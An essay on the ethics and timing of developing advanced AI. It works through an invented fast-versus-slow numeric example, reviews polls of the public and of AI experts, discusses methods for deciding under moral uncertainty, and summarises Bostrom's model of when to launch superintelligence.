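Suppose a government can develop advanced AI fast or slowly. Either path would bring new knowledge, raise the incomes of two groups of equal size, and carry some risk of human extinction. All the numbers are made up.

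| | Fast path | Slow path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New knowledge | 100 units | 40 units |
| Part of it that only AI holds | 80 units | 20 units |
| Part of it that people hold too | 20 units | 20 units |
| Income of the well-off group | from 100 to 200 | from 100 to 150 |
| Income of the poor group | from 2 to 2.2 | from 2 to 4 |
| Chance of human extinction | 10% | 2% |

To compare the paths, we can count each doubling of a group's income as one point, since an extra dollar usually does less for someone who already has a lot. On the fast path, the well-off get one doubling and the poor get about a seventh of one, for a total of 1.14 points. On the slow path, the well-off get a little over half a doubling and the poor get a whole one, for a total of 1.58. We also assume that extinction is a loss of 20 points and that there are gains only if humans survive.

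If knowledge has no value in itself, the expected scores (calculated before rounding) are:

- Fast path: 90% of 1.14, minus 10% of 20, which is -0.98.
- Slow path: 98% of 1.58, minus 2% of 20, which is 1.15.

The slow path wins by 2.13 points, but that could change if knowledge is good in itself, whoever holds it. Allowing for the risk of extinction, the fast path produces 90 units of knowledge on average and the slow path 39.2. The fast path therefore wins if each of the extra 50.8 units is worth more than about 0.042 points, or a twenty-fourth of a doubling of one group's income.

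If only knowledge held by people counts, the slow path is better even if a unit is worth a million points. It brings 19.6 units on average and the fast path 18, because people would learn the same amount on either path but are more likely to survive on the slow one. So someone who thinks knowledge is the greatest good, but that only people can have it, will choose the same path as someone who thinks it has no intrinsic value.

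A successionist might say that the AI's knowledge would still have value after humans were gone. On that view, the fast path is certain to bring all 100 units and the slow path all 40, so the threshold falls from 0.042 to about 0.035. The change is small because humans would probably survive on either path. How bad we think extinction is matters more.

| What counts | Value of a unit above which the fast path wins |
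| --- | --- |
| Knowledge has no intrinsic value | The slow path always wins |
| Only knowledge held by people | The slow path always wins |
| All knowledge, if humans survive | 0.042 |
| All knowledge, even after human extinction | 0.035 |
| All knowledge if humans survive, with the poor group's doublings counting three times | 0.076 |
| All knowledge if humans survive, with extinction as a loss of 1,000 points | 1.59 |

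Giving the poor extra weight nearly doubles the threshold, while giving them less weight can reverse the verdict even if knowledge has no value in itself. If every dollar counts equally, the fast path adds 100.2 units to the two groups' incomes and the slow path adds only 52. After allowing for the chance of extinction, the fast path is ahead by about 39 units. It is then the better path unless extinction is as bad as losing more than 490 units, almost five times the two groups' combined starting income.

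The verdict can therefore depend on who is able to hold knowledge and how much the poor count, as well as on whether knowledge has any intrinsic value. People who argue only about intrinsic value may be overlooking what decides the verdict.

The example leaves out medicine, so it doesn't count people who would die waiting for treatments on the slow path. It also ignores whether the AI systems are happy or miserable, and any political harm from a widening gap between rich and poor. It includes everyone who might ever be born in the 20 points for extinction, and treats a unit of knowledge as worth the same however much we already have. The result for knowledge held by people also assumes that they learn the same amount on both paths. If they learned 30 units on the fast path and 20 on the slow one, the fast path would come out ahead once a unit was worth more than about 0.29.

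### Which values people hold

Most people who want advanced AI seem to want it for what it would bring. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, the most popular reasons for developing it were solving major social and scientific problems and creating abundance. Replacement and extinction were among the top reasons against developing it. About 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

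The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and participants read its descriptions of the key terms, so the exact figures deserve some caution. People who dislike the idea of being replaced also might not reject Shiller's proposal, in which people gradually choose to have fewer children. A poll would have to describe that proposal to find out what people think of it.

Some people think creating AI is wrong whatever its consequences, so no forecast could change their minds. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans rejected this view, while the rest either accepted it or weren't sure. A large part of the public may therefore not be weighing benefits against risks.

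The evidence about people who build AI is thinner. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place, but doesn't think the view is common. Anecdotes like these show little more than that some people hold this view.

There is better evidence on whether experts think AI systems could matter for their own sake. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 57% agreed that some present or future AIs may have a welfare we should care about. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.29 for academics. But safety researchers mostly wanted to build human-beating AI "eventually, but not soon". Taking AI's interests seriously evidently doesn't commit anyone to wanting AI quickly. (Only about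 ten of the participants were safety researchers, and only a tenth of the people invited took part.)

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed researchers on whether developers should build AI that has experiences. On a scale from -2 to 2, the average response was 0.06 to the statement that developers should actively try to build such systems, and -0.70 to the statement that they never should. So researchers on average were neutral about trying and opposed to a ban. The successionist's case may depend on creating minds that feel, but few of the people who might create them seem to regard doing so as an urgent duty.

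### Whether values or forecasts divide people

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the American public. In surveys from 2024, 56% of experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center, 2025). This could be because experts know more, because they value different things, or because they earn their living from AI. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

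Researchers and the public are closer on what could go wrong. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, who were more positive than the public about AI's benefits but shared many of the public's concerns. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) sorts the researchers' answers to an open question about what worried them most. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, jobs in 7.1%, inequality in 3.8% and existential risk in 3.4%.

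The last figure is easy to misread, because a person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is happening already. Jain (2026) reports a similar pattern among voters in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Many of the 27% probably don't really believe their answer, or don't think politicians can do anything about the risk. That seems more likely than a quarter of voters being indifferent to the death of everyone they know.

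A forecast alone doesn't settle the verdict on advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. AI has advanced so much since then that the survey is now mainly of historical interest, but an optimist of this kind could still reasonably favour either speed or caution, depending on how they weigh the harm of an extremely bad outcome against the benefit of a good one.

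In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) make the most direct attempt to separate values from forecasts. They used AI models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the pair. On existential risk, 40.1% of root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and only 11.1% about values.

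The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether we could recover from a failure. Values matter more in some other disputes. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree partly about whether a change that is good on average needs urgent action to help the people it harms. About a third of the disagreements about AI companionship were over values.

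These results are good evidence that arguments about AI risk are mostly about what will happen. They are weaker evidence that values don't matter, because values that everyone in a debate shares can't show up as a disagreement. If LeCun and Yampolskiy both assume that only human beings count, neither has any reason to mention it, though the assumption might decide which path each would choose. Koçak and colleagues try to deal with this by having the models fill in unstated premises, and 42.5% of the value premises they found were unstated. But a model that fills in whatever makes an argument sensible will probably fill in a conventional value. The value of knowledge also hardly comes up when the question is whether AI could do great harm to humans.

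Forecasts and preferences also tend to go together. In Field's survey, people who wanted AI soon tended to agree that we can always turn it off if it behaves badly, averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Tech Brew (2025) reports that researchers in the larger survey who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. People's forecasts may shape what they want, but people who want something badly also tend to find reasons to think it's safe, and we can't tell from either survey which happened here.

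### Deciding when you aren't sure which values are right

A sensible person could be unsure about most of the value judgements in the two-path example. Someone who can't say whether an AI's knowledge counts still has to choose a path, and if they refuse, other people will usually choose for them.

One way to handle uncertainty about values is to work out how good each option is according to each moral theory, multiply by how likely you think the theory is to be true, and add up the results. Suppose you are sure that knowledge held by people has intrinsic value, but think there is only a 10% chance that knowledge held only by AI does. You then count each unit that only AI holds as a tenth of a unit. The fast path brings 28 units and the slow path 22, or 25.2 and about 21.6 after allowing for extinction. The fast path is now better only if a full unit is worth more than about 0.59, fourteen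 times the earlier threshold. If you think the chance that AI-held knowledge has intrinsic value is below about 3%, the slow path is better whatever a unit is worth.

This way of handling doubt goes wrong when one theory implies that the stakes are enormous. Suppose you are 99% sure that knowledge has no intrinsic value, and you give the remaining 1% to a theory on which every unit is worth 10 points, whoever holds it. The expected value of a unit is then 0.1 points, which is above 0.042, so by this method you should take the fast path. The large value in that theory determines your choice, even though you are almost certain the theory is false.

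The stakes can be very large under other theories too. If you give a 1% chance to the view that extinction is as bad as losing a billion points, because it would prevent trillions of future lives, the slow path comes out far ahead. The choice then depends on which unlikely theory has the largest product of stakes and probability, and few of us can judge that reliably. Anyone who wanted to win the argument could also keep inventing theories with higher stakes.

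Even when the numbers are modest, points on different theories may not measure the same thing. Ross thought knowledge better than pleasure, and Sidgwick thought it had no value apart from happiness, but we can't work out from their books how many of Ross's units equal one of Sidgwick's. One remedy is to rescale each theory so that the gap between its best and worst options is always the same. With only two options, this means you choose the option favoured by theories with the higher combined probability, so the 1% theory can no longer outweigh all the others. But a theory on which the choice hardly matters then gets as much influence as an equally likely one on which it matters enormously, which also seems wrong.

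Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have developed another approach, a parliament of moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A theory with a 1% chance of being true gets one seat in a hundred, however large the values it assigns to outcomes.

Bargaining makes this better than a simple vote. Suppose a fifth of the delegates think AI-held knowledge is very valuable, while the rest care mainly about people. The minority would lose a vote between the two paths. But they could agree to support the slow path in return for a promise to use much more AI for pure research once the risk has fallen. The majority would give up little, and the minority would get most of what they want, since a theorem proved in 2060 is nearly as good as the same theorem proved in 2030.

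It isn't obvious what rules the parliament should have, and the rules affect the result. If a bare majority can decide everything, delegates who hold 51% of the seats have no need to bargain. To avoid this, we could imagine the delegates bargaining as if a lottery weighted by votes would settle each question. We also have to decide whether two slightly different versions of hedonism are one party or two. And one seat in a hundred may be too few for a theory on which we risk a real disaster, such as AI systems suffering on a vast scale. Still, for a choice like this one, a method with vague rules seems better than one that lets whoever names the biggest number control the result.

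### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

The two-path example leaves out people who die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes them the centre of the argument. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and leaves future generations and the interests of digital minds for other work. His analysis also gives intelligence and knowledge no value for their own sake, and counts them only because superintelligence might cure diseases, stop ageing and make life better.

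His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one:

1. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average.
2. With it, suppose that everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average.
3. If the launch has some chance of killing everyone at once, it gives people 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of survival.
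4. This is more than 40 years as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%.

The 97% figure applies only if we care about nothing except the average number of years left to existing people, and if the alternative is never to build superintelligence, so it isn't a recommendation. It is so high mostly because the assumed benefit is huge. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%.

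Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom adds a rate at which the risk falls. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait under his formula is about nine years, by which time the risk would be about 19%. If it starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is only eight months. Very slow safety progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

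Under the same model, launching now with the 10% risk from the two-path example gives people 1,260 years on average. Launching later with the 2% risk gives those still alive 1,372 years on average, but about one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. The two options are equal if the wait is about three and a half years. So if the slow path took five years longer, someone who accepted the model would choose the fast path, even if they placed no value on knowledge or successors.

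Whether concern for human welfare favours speed depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose that, if we survive, a thousand times as many people will live in the future as are alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction by eight percentage points then saves, on average, eighty times today's population. That is worth far more than a faster launch could give everyone now alive. Bostrom points out that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be best from this impersonal perspective, which includes future people, if they reduced existential risk. That result is consistent with the case for speed, which considers only the welfare of people now alive.

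Even existing people care about more than how many years they have left. Many want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives may roughly balance out, because old people who would gain from an early launch love their grandchildren, while young people who would gain from a later one love their grandparents. This seems right about family, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which gives people of every age a reason to wait.

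Bostrom argues that, in his model, giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. In the two-path example, giving more weight to the poor favours the slow path. The same value judgement leads to opposite results because the forecasts differ. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring health and abundance to everyone, while on the invented fast path the poor gain almost nothing. A person who cares most about the poor therefore has to ask who will get the benefits before taking a side.

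By contrast, the best delay is much longer if, as some people think, it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond that. Superintelligence would then offer less, and the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom thinks this view is mistaken and comes from associating old age with illness and loneliness. He is probably right that healthy people of seventy would still want to live, but one could still doubt that the thirteenth century of a person's life would be worth as much as the third decade. He also considers a version in which extra years gradually matter less, which makes the best delay somewhat longer.

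Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, because nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could make things worse. He tentatively advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then being ready to pause before fully deploying it. He expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years.

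That advice works only if a pause is still possible when the time comes. If companies or countries are racing each other, each will be afraid to stop first, and moving quickly now may leave no time to slow down.

Bostrom has also said that he wouldn't endorse the interests of existing people as the whole of ethics, but that existing people might have a caucus in a moral parliament. Their delegates would have a strong case against waiting fifty years for a small reduction in risk, and delegates for future generations would have an equally strong case against launching at a 10% risk to save three and a half years. A pause of a few years just before deployment might suit both groups, if it actually removed most of the risk.
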